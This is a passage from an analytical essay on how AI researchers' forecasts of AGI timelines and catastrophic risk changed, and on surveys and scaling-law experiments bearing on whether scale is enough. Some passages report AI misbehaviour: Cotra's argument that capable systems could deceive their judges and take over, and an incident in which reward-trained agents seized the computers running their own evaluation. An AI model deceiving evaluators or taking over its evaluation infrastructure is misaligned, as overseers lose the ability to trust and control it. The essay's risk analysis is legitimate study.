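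Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. His new guess, made without much confidence, was 5 to 20 years. At a conference that week, he said he had recently changed his mind about how well AI systems could reason, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*. He also expected them to have learned from novels and Machiavelli how to manipulate people.

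Hinton's explanation rests largely on comparing digital models with brains. Developers can train thousands of identical copies of a model on different data and compute how each copy's parameters should change. They then apply the average of those changes to every copy, so each one gains what all of them learned. In a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange shares about a trillion numbers. People can't share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to use language, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about a hundred bits.

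This was as true of the networks Hinton trained in 2012 as of GPT-4, so it can't by itself explain why he changed his mind in 2023. His opinion of how well digital models learn had changed. He pointed out that GPT-4 had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, and he concluded that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. A sceptic can answer that GPT-4 was trained on thousands of times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that a system that needs so much text learns poorly.

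Bengio had worried for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. Andy Matuschak's note *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes him as saying that he would probably not have signed without an "unexpected acceleration". That July he told the United States Senate that human-level AI, which he had once put decades or even centuries away, might arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. He had changed his mind about both the timing and the danger, and at first he stressed the danger of misuse. He told O'Brien that language models already passed the Turing test, at least on the surface, and that his main concern was people using them for disinformation, cyberattacks and attempts to destabilise democracies.

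Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, started out more sceptical and assumed that machines were centuries away from rivalling human thought. In June 2022 he published an article in The Economist to show how empty GPT-3 was. For example, it gave a date when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he thought about AI "practically all the time", with terror. One system after another had done what he had expected to be out of reach.

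All three changed their minds after watching a few products, mainly ChatGPT and GPT-4, do things they had not expected to see for decades. None of them named a scaling law or a compute trend as the cause. Their testimony is good evidence that recent capabilities raised alarm, but it supports the narrower claim about scaling only to the extent that scaling explains those capabilities.

### Amodei, Cotra and the trend itself

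The founders of Anthropic came closest to being persuaded by scaling in the strict sense. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says that some of them noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter. They plotted the compute used by the largest models and found it was growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of them, then at OpenAI, developed scaling laws for language models, and partly because of these laws they led the effort to train GPT-3. They concluded that AI might have effects comparable to the industrial revolution's, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe.

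Scaling made Amodei's concern about safety more urgent but did not cause it. He and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, three years before GPT-2. His estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome has been fairly stable since, at 10% to 25% in 2023 and 25% in 2025. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes the world as "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, which is mainly a claim about timing.

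Ajeya Cotra explicitly linked compute to when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. In 2020, as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, she circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She defined TAI as AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the industrial revolution. Her method compares how much compute it would take to train such a system with how much the biggest spender could afford, both of which change every year.

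Nobody knows the first quantity, so Cotra estimated it from biology. One anchor is a human childhood. If the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then thirty years, or roughly a billion seconds, comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Another anchor is all of evolution, at around 10⁴¹ FLOP. She placed estimates for a neural network about as powerful as the brain, trained by present methods, between these two. Those estimates depend on how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which may be a second for predicting a word and years for running a company. She gave the neural-network anchors a combined 65% of the weight. She adjusted the childhood estimate upward because machines learn less efficiently than children, and gave it only 5%. She reserved 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors was high enough.

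This gives a probability distribution for the requirement *R*, measured in FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. The rest is arithmetic:

$$P(\text{TAI by year } t) = P\big(R \times 2^{-(t-2020)/h} \le S(t) \times F(t)\big)$$

Here *h* is the number of years in which algorithmic progress halves the requirement (Cotra assumed two to three), *S(t)* is the most anyone will spend on a training run in year *t*, and *F(t)* is the FLOP that a dollar buys. Suppose, in round numbers, the requirement is 10³⁴ FLOP and the largest affordable run in 2020 is 10²⁴. The gap is a factor of 10¹⁰, or about 33 doublings. If algorithms and hardware each contribute 0.4 doublings a year and spending contributes 0.5, the gap closes by 1.3 doublings a year and disappears in the mid-2040s. A requirement a thousand times smaller would bring the date forward by less than eight years. Because the trends are exponential,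 even enormous uncertainty about biology makes the date uncertain by only a few decades.

The median in the 2020 report was around 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved it to about 2040 and raised the chance of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One of her reasons was that deep learning had continued to improve with scale without any major failure, and in some areas had improved surprisingly fast. Another was that training on short tasks, such as predicting the next word, now looked more likely to be enough, which greatly reduces the compute required. But she had also lowered the level of capability she required, on the theoretical argument, which she could have made in 2020, that AI able to automate AI research would be enough because it could produce the remaining capabilities.

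Cotra's forecast is not evidence that scaling is enough, because she assumed that a known kind of training would work with enough compute and then estimated when someone could pay for it. Yudkowsky attacked the forecast for this reason in 2021, arguing that the compute a brain uses tells us little about what a quite different design would need. The forecast also covers only when transformative AI might arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Cotra addressed the danger in a 2022 essay, arguing that the easiest route to transformative AI would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific countermeasures. She reasoned that training would reward systems for appearing to do well, and that a capable system could earn more reward by deceiving the people who judge it.

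### LeCun, Marcus, Yudkowsky and the two public letters

LeCun had the same evidence as the two colleagues who shared his prize, but he did not change his mind as they did. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over were "preposterously ridiculous". He thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He expects machines built in other ways to surpass people eventually, but he thinks their designers will be able to give them safe objectives. So even if scaling language models did produce human-level intelligence, that would remove only one of his reasons for not worrying.

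Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, published an essay in 2022 claiming that the field was hitting a wall. A year later he signed the same pause letter as Bengio. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the letter in March 2023, a week after GPT-4 came out, and asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Marcus explained that AI can be risky without being anywhere near general intelligence, because unreliable systems used by millions of people can spread falsehoods and help criminals. He still held this position in late 2026, when Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on Business Insider, described him as worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but unable to see a credible near-term route to extinction.

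Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. His view of scaling did change, and he said in 2023 that GPT-4 was somewhat smarter than he had expected its technology to get. This barely affected his estimate of the danger, which was already close to the maximum. MIRI, the institute he co-founded, has kept the same position. MIRI's *The Problem* reports that the institute's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upwards of 90% unless governments intervene soon.

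A second public statement came in May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. It was a single sentence, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is a better record of opinion about extinction than the pause letter, which people supported for quite different reasons, as Marcus's signature shows. Neither document addresses whether scaling is enough for AGI.

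An expert's view of scaling is therefore a poor guide to their view of the danger. Amodei expects a great deal from scaling and fears the result, while Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about scaling but wanted a pause.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dated forecasts

Most of these people described their earlier views after giving them up, but Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland left a numerical record of theirs. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 he, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

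| Forecaster and date | Change in median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, during 2020 | 2050 to 2030 | None recorded |
| Lifland, July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | AI beat his forecasts on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
| Kokotajlo, December 2022 | 2029 to 2027 | None recorded |
| Lifland, January 2024 | 2050 to 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and Cotra's update |
| Lifland, December 2024 | 2035 to 2032 | An early forecasting model; high scores on a test of AI research engineering |
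| Kokotajlo, February 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | An argument about the gap between tests and real work; the "pretraining slowdown" |
| Lifland, July 2025 | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools can slow people down |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 | to about 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |

The largest change is the hardest to interpret. In 2020, Kokotajlo's median fell by twenty years, from 2050 to 2030. GPT-3 and Cotra's draft both came out that year, and either could explain the drop, but the list gives no reason for it. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the 2050 figure is a later reconstruction from a 40% chance by 2040, and the 2030 figure was his date for a "point of no return", which is not quite the same as AGI.

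The only explicit mention of scaling in the strict sense is Kokotajlo's. He said the pretraining slowdown of 2024 had probably shaped his intuitions. It made his forecast date later by one year, as one would expect if he took scaling seriously as evidence. The other recorded reasons are mostly test scores, improvements to forecasting models and conversations with other forecasters.

In 2026 their forecasts moved earlier again. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the date at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.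 One reason was that he now thought the time horizon measured by METR was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Another was his impression of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to cut the time horizon he thought such automation would require from three years to one.

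The most abrupt revision came in November. METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8, since they counted the 80% in logarithms). Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that level less than a 4% chance. They all now expected AI to be able to replace a company's entire human research staff at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

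Some of their methods simply continue recent trends, and others add the effect of AI improving itself. The simplest extends the recent rate with no further acceleration and gives the second half of 2027. Another extends the speed-ups that programmers say they get from AI and gives mid-2028. The authors published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

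### The warnings of late 2026

Several people much closer to the leading companies spoke out between September and November 2026. Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI do what its developers intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Antena 3 reported that Hinton said 10% over that period was not an unreasonable estimate. In late 2024 his own estimate was 10% to 20% over thirty years. His comment suggests he thinks the danger has come closer, though he did not necessarily adopt the 10% figure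 as his own.

Coxon's resignation is well documented, but there is little evidence that he changed his mind, because he doesn't say in any of his widely reported statements what he believed when he took the job. He told the Wall Street Journal that the world was heading for the more aggressive scenarios, in which matters could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to the Greek site Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026). In a follow-up quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger called the risk from current models low. He said he worried instead about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, a process he said was moving faster than Anthropic had expected.

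Christiano gives the fullest account, and his earlier forecasts can be compared with his recent ones. He led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed safety at the US government's AI institute, and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel), a late 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 15% chance by 2030, and 40% by 2040, of AI capable of building a structure around the sun to capture its energy. Earlier that year he had put the chance of an eventual AI takeover at 22%. When he returned to the podcast, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

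A 15% chance spread over the six years to 2030 is about 2.5 percentage points a year, so Christiano's estimate for the coming year rose more than tenfold, though this comparison is rough because the milestones differ. His estimate of the risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives changed much less. Dividing a 10% risk of takeover by a one-in-three chance of superintelligence gives 30%. In a lecture published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put it at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way. Both figures are above 22%, but he is more alarmed mostly because his timeline is shorter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi, likewise wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that, apart from the timing, this was close to the world Christiano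 might have described in 2016. Matuschak's note quotes Christiano calling superintelligent AI the most likely cause of his own death in 2023, and he told his audience in 2026 that it was the most likely cause of theirs.

Christiano said his expectations about speed had changed that autumn because of how well AI was performing on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and because of the METR report. His September statement had already described how progress could speed up, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He thinks that if AI takes over AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This fear requires scaling and other known methods to produce systems good enough at research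 to find whatever ideas are missing, but it does not require scaling to be enough for superintelligence. Someone convinced that AGI needs several breakthroughs could therefore accept the whole argument and be just as frightened.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about that mechanism in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would drive such a runaway improvement over the next three years with a roughly fixed supply of chips, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He accepts that AI research will get faster, but he thinks there is too little evidence to show that the feedback would continue for long.

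The METR report is a weak basis for settling this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence and that METR depends on the company for access. Using a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) that OpenAI's data on real research work show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap grew between June and October. Mowshowitz, however, found METR's result unsurprising, noting in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

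Incidents with unauthorised agents figure less in these accounts than the headlines suggest. Christiano used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for the conditional half of the risk. The agents, which had been rewarded for high scores in training, took over the computers running their own evaluation, and he thinks a real takeover attempt would follow much the same course. The difference, in his view, is that these agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take control of everything. The incident is evidence about how such systems behave, which scaling laws do not provide. But he cited speed when he explained why he had become more alarmed that autumn.

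Coxon drew some comfort from the same incident. According to *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, on the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy, he said such "warning shots" made an agreement among American laboratories more realistic, though he still did not think the world was on course to prevent a global race. The three participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study who became less worried after GPT-4 had reasoned similarly.

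### What personal accounts leave out

People hear about changes of mind when the person is famous or the change is dramatic. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reported that Coxon's resignation post had more than 125 million views. A researcher who became less worried in 2023 would have had no reason to resign and little reason to write about it. Some researchers do dissent publicly, such as Aidan Gomez, an inventor of the transformer, who told O'Brien that talk of extinction relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination". But most of these dissenters are reporting a view they always held. In the AI Impacts surveys, the average risk estimate rose by only a point or two, so a collection of famous cases greatly exaggerates how much the field has moved.

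Public statements also come late, or for mixed reasons. Hinton spoke out when he left Google, so he may have changed his mind earlier. Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead a Google team on AI ethics, complained to O'Brien that Hinton had stayed silent about present harms during his years of influence there. Employees of AI companies may also gain from making their products sound powerful. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said some of the September warnings could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' stock-market listings, according to International Business Times. This explanation fits Coxon poorly, because he gave up his job and accused the companies of recklessness.

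Another problem is that even forecasters who write things down can forget why they changed their minds. Lifland says twice that he forgets why his median moved, once by twelve years. Both times he offers a likely cause, which for the smaller change was time spent among people with shorter timelines. People who kept no such record may give whatever reason now seems best, and scaling is an obvious candidate.

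The accounts are not independent either. Lifland was taking account of Cotra's update, and Cotra and Christiano are married, as Mother Jones points out. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that Christiano's interview had moved him further towards an early date. The AI Futures Project, Christiano and others all revised their forecasts within two weeks of the METR report, mostly in response to that one partly redacted document, so treating each revision as separate evidence counts the same document several times. Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) that many of these forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have acted on months before.

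The publicity around ChatGPT makes the personal accounts from 2023 harder to interpret, as it does that year's survey results. Amodei and Cotra are the most informative cases because they changed their views before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the scaling trend was already visible but there was hardly any publicity. Both already took the danger seriously, and the trend changed their view of when to expect it.

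## Surveys on whether current methods are enough

Most of the people in these accounts explained when they expect superhuman AI or how dangerous they think it will be. Few addressed whether scaling is enough to produce it. Surveys that ask researchers this directly are much rarer than surveys about when it will arrive, and the answers seem more sceptical. In the best-known one, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

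### The AAAI survey

The figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers who wrote a report on 17 topics, including AGI. The society also surveyed its members and wider community on the same topics, and 475 people responded. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America (AAAI, 2025).

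According to *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* (Barfield, 2025), the survey's AGI question asked about "scaling up current approaches". 76% of respondents rated this "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The 76% is probably a share of only some of the 475 respondents, although Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presents it as a share of all of them. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning, 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), and 36% answered the questions in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* chapter. If a similar share chose AGI, between about 150 and 260 people answered. With 150 answers, chance alone could move the result by about seven percentage points either way, which would still leave a large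 majority.

Who the respondents were matters more. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Anyone who believes this will doubt that scaling up neural networks is enough. Many of these respondents also work on reasoning, so they know its difficulties well but have a stake in the alternatives. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge University programme on the future of AI, made a similar point to Barfield about careers. People who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them, so a mainly academic sample will contain fewer of these optimists.

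The panel was less definite than the survey respondents. Its chapter on reasoning lists as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods. According to its chapter on embodied AI, researchers may already have some, or even most, of the building blocks for a robot with human-level abilities.

### From "current approaches" to "language models"

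Press reports narrowed the respondents' view of current AI approaches to a view of language models. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, refers to language models, but the article itself refers to current AI approaches. Barfield used the result to support LeCun's narrower claim that scaling up language models won't lead to human-level AI, and a photo caption on Barfield's article in another outlet applied the survey's words directly to language models. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) also replaced current AI approaches with language models.

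This narrower claim follows from the original one, because if scaling up any current approach is unlikely to produce AGI, so is scaling up language models. But it understates how broad the doubt was, since current approaches also include systems that learn by reinforcement in games, simulations or robots.

Other accounts overstate the survey's findings. In *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website, Brodsky writes that most of the researchers think deep learning alone isn't enough. That would mean that even new ideas within deep learning wouldn't be enough, but the scaling question didn't cover those. A separate result reported by RTInsights, that 84% think neural networks alone are insufficient, is better evidence for the claim. In *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, Landymore treats an insufficient method as one that leads nowhere, but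 large models could be an essential part of AGI and still need something added.

In *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, zohaibahd writes that the respondents were judging whether to add more computing power and data to current models. Many respondents may have understood the question in this strict sense of scaling. Stuart Russell, who helped organise the report, seems to have meant the same thing when he said, as quoted by Landymore, that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued.

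But "current approaches" can also mean much more. OpenAI had only recently begun to put large amounts of compute into reasoning when the survey used the phrase. One respondent could have counted this as a current approach, and another as the kind of new idea that scaling lacked. Two researchers could therefore make the same prediction and give opposite answers. For example, both might expect AGI to be a large neural network, trained mostly as today, but with a new training method that lets it go on learning after release. A researcher who considers that method a refinement would answer "likely", while one who considers it the missing idea would answer "very unlikely".

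The other terms are loose too. The Decoder notes that the field has no agreed definition of AGI or test for it, and "unlikely" could mean a 5% or a 35% chance. The result shows that most of these researchers did not expect scaling up current methods to be enough, but not how much they thought was missing or how long it would take to find.

The survey is also old for this field. The respondents answered before the AI agents and test results of 2026, and some of their views were probably out of date even then. Henry Kautz, who led the report's chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems and that perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology. Rodney Brooks, who led the chapter on perceptions of AI, saw the opposite mistake and told Gizmodo that public discussion accepts too much hype.

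Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the survey question, so it is impossible to say whether the events of 2026 changed the 76% figure. AAAI did follow up the AGI chapter with a video discussion among members of the report team, which AIhub published in December 2025 in *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*.

### Asking what caused past progress

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked what had driven AI progress so far. The question, described by Grace and colleagues, covered five inputs: researcher effort, the falling cost of computation, work on larger training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. For each input, respondents estimated how much slower AI would have progressed if only half as much had been available over the past decade.

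Respondents thought AI progress would have slowed the most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and the least if researcher effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. They considered all five inputs important. Grace and colleagues took the fairly even spread across inputs as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of that progress.

This is weaker evidence against scaling, because three of the five inputs (cheap computing, funding and larger datasets) contribute to scaling. A respondent could rate cheap computing and better algorithms about equally and still believe that most progress came from scale.

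It is tempting to settle this by adding up the answers, as if each one were that input's share of the credit. They can't be used this way, as two simple cases show. In the first, the pace of progress *r* depends on all five inputs multiplied together:

$$r = k\,x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$$

Halving any one input halves the pace, so the correct answer is 50% for every input and the total is 250%. In the second case, the inputs contribute separately:

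$$r = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

Halving an input now removes only half of what that input contributed. If all five contribute equally, the correct answer is 10% for each, and the total is 50% however the contributions are divided. Real progress is probably closer to the first case, because a better algorithm is more useful to someone with a large computer. When inputs interact like this, there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

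The inputs also overlap, because funding pays for researchers, chips and data, and researchers produce the algorithms. Someone who imagines half the funding may also be imagining half as much of the other inputs.

The word "half" is also ambiguous. In an invented example, the price of some amount of computation falls from $100 to $1 over the decade. Half of that fall could mean a final price of about $50, if the dollar saving is halved, or $10, if the price falls tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered 0% or 100%. The ranking of the inputs is therefore more useful than the percentages, but even the ranking is only modest evidence of what researchers believed about the past.

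### Seventeen interviews and a poll of 103

After the release of GPT-4, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts what they thought the first human-level AI would most likely look like. Seven expected something broadly like a scaled-up language model, and four expected something quite different. The other six have no recorded answer either way.

Even the seven expected more than strict scaling. At a minimum, they expected changes to the architecture and training, better reinforcement learning, and extra software to help the model plan and act. Two of them also argued that people should concentrate on language models, however likely these are to lead to human-level AI, because researchers can study them now and cannot study a design that nobody has invented. This is advice about priorities more than a forecast. The interviewees had also chosen to work on the dangers of advanced AI, so they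 were probably more inclined than most researchers to take present systems seriously.

Daniel Filan, one of the doubters, pointed out that many people once expected the first general system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because that was the exciting breakthrough of its day. He suspected that people were now making the same mistake with language models. (The comparison works in both directions, since many people who were asked in the AlphaGo years what was missing would not have named next-word prediction either.)

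The more recent source is an online poll that the technology publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives answers from 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. Of these, 52.4% said that reaching AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods are enough, and 26.2% that they might be. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for.

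With a sample of only 103, the 52.4% could be off by about ten points through chance alone. The difference from AAAI's 76% is larger than that, but it does not show that researchers became more confident in scaling. The two groups differed, with 44% of the Cybernews respondents in Europe and only 21% in North America. The answer options also differed, so someone who gives current methods a 30% chance could choose "unlikely" in the AAAI survey and "might be enough" in the Cybernews poll.

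### Doubting scaling and expecting AGI soon

The Cybernews respondents also estimated when AGI will arrive. In Playtech's figures, 22.3% said that it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together, these groups make up 68 of the 103 respondents (66%). Since 54 respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, at least 19 of them must also have said that it already exists or will arrive within five years.

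Some of the 19 could have contradicted themselves by saying both that AGI exists and that it still needs a breakthrough. But if no one did, the 80 people who didn't say AGI exists include all 54 who think it needs a breakthrough and 45 who expect it within five years, so at least 19 people still hold both of those views.

There is nothing inconsistent about expecting AGI soon and thinking that scaling isn't enough, as long as one expects the missing ideas soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives known methods a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040. If they fail, she thinks there is an even chance that someone will find and apply the missing ideas by then:

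$$P(\text{AGI by 2040}) = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

She would answer "unlikely" in the AAAI survey and still think AGI will probably arrive by 2040. Many real researchers may reason this way. AAAI's conference is one of the six venues from which AI Impacts draws its respondents. In December 2024, while the AAAI panel was at work, the average AI Impacts forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042.

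Brodsky's article names Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, among the industry leaders who suggest that scaling could put AGI within reach. In January 2026, however, Hassabis said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", according to Fortune (2026). He named gaps including continuous learning, long-term memory and planning. The Decoder lists nearly the same gaps among the weaknesses that the AAAI panel found. Hassabis and the panel's sceptics therefore agree on much of what is missing, and a person's forecast depends on how hard they think those gaps will be to close.

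Christiano thought AI might help find the ideas, which is one reason to expect them soon. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of respondents thought that AI systems can already speed up their own development with little human help, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. David Krueger, one of the 17 interviewees, thought human-level AI would probably need many components that nobody had invented yet, but that automating AI research could make them practical. He found it highly plausible that the world could go from nearly normal to having out-of-control superhuman AI in less than a month.

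Another possible explanation is that people answer each question separately, without comparing their answers. AI Impacts' respondents put the automation of all tasks and of all occupations more than fifty years apart, so survey answers can be inconsistent. "Breakthrough" is also a vague word, and someone who thinks the field has one every year concedes little by saying that AGI needs another.

Like Marcus, some respondents both doubted scaling and worried about AI. About 64% of the Cybernews respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 16 of those respondents also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

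## Training experiments: what changes when only scale changes

Surveys record what researchers expect from scaling, but researchers can also test its effects by training models that differ only in size, data and compute, and comparing them. These experiments provide the most direct evidence about scaling in the strict sense, and they show very clearly that larger models predict text better. It is much less clear which abilities come with better prediction, and whether dangerous behaviour does too.

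### Fitting a curve to many models

Researchers usually measure a model's performance by its loss. They give the trained model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, so lower is better. A loss of 3 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%. Branwen's bits per character measure the same thing in other units. Researchers then fit a scaling law to the losses of all the models and use it to predict the losses of models nobody has trained.

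Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this at OpenAI with models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, using between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. When the model's size was the only thing holding it back, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N_c$ is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling *N* lowers the loss by about 5%, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and compute, with no sign of levelling off. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. This is evidence that size matters more than clever design, at least among variants of the transformer.

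"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers took this seriously, and most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

The advice from Kaplan's team was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Much of the disagreement came from the training schedule, which makes large corrections to the parameters at first and finer ones towards the end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through. A model halfway through a long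 schedule hasn't yet had its fine corrections, so it has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ends at that point. This distorted the team's estimate of how much extra data helps.

To test their own recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. A laboratory could therefore get a clearly better model from the same compute and basic design by dividing the compute differently between model size and data, though it took research to find the better division.

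Hoffmann's result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers now exceed it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because the rule only minimises the loss for a given training budget. A smaller model trained for longer costs less to run.

### A worked example, and a correction to it

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in one formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

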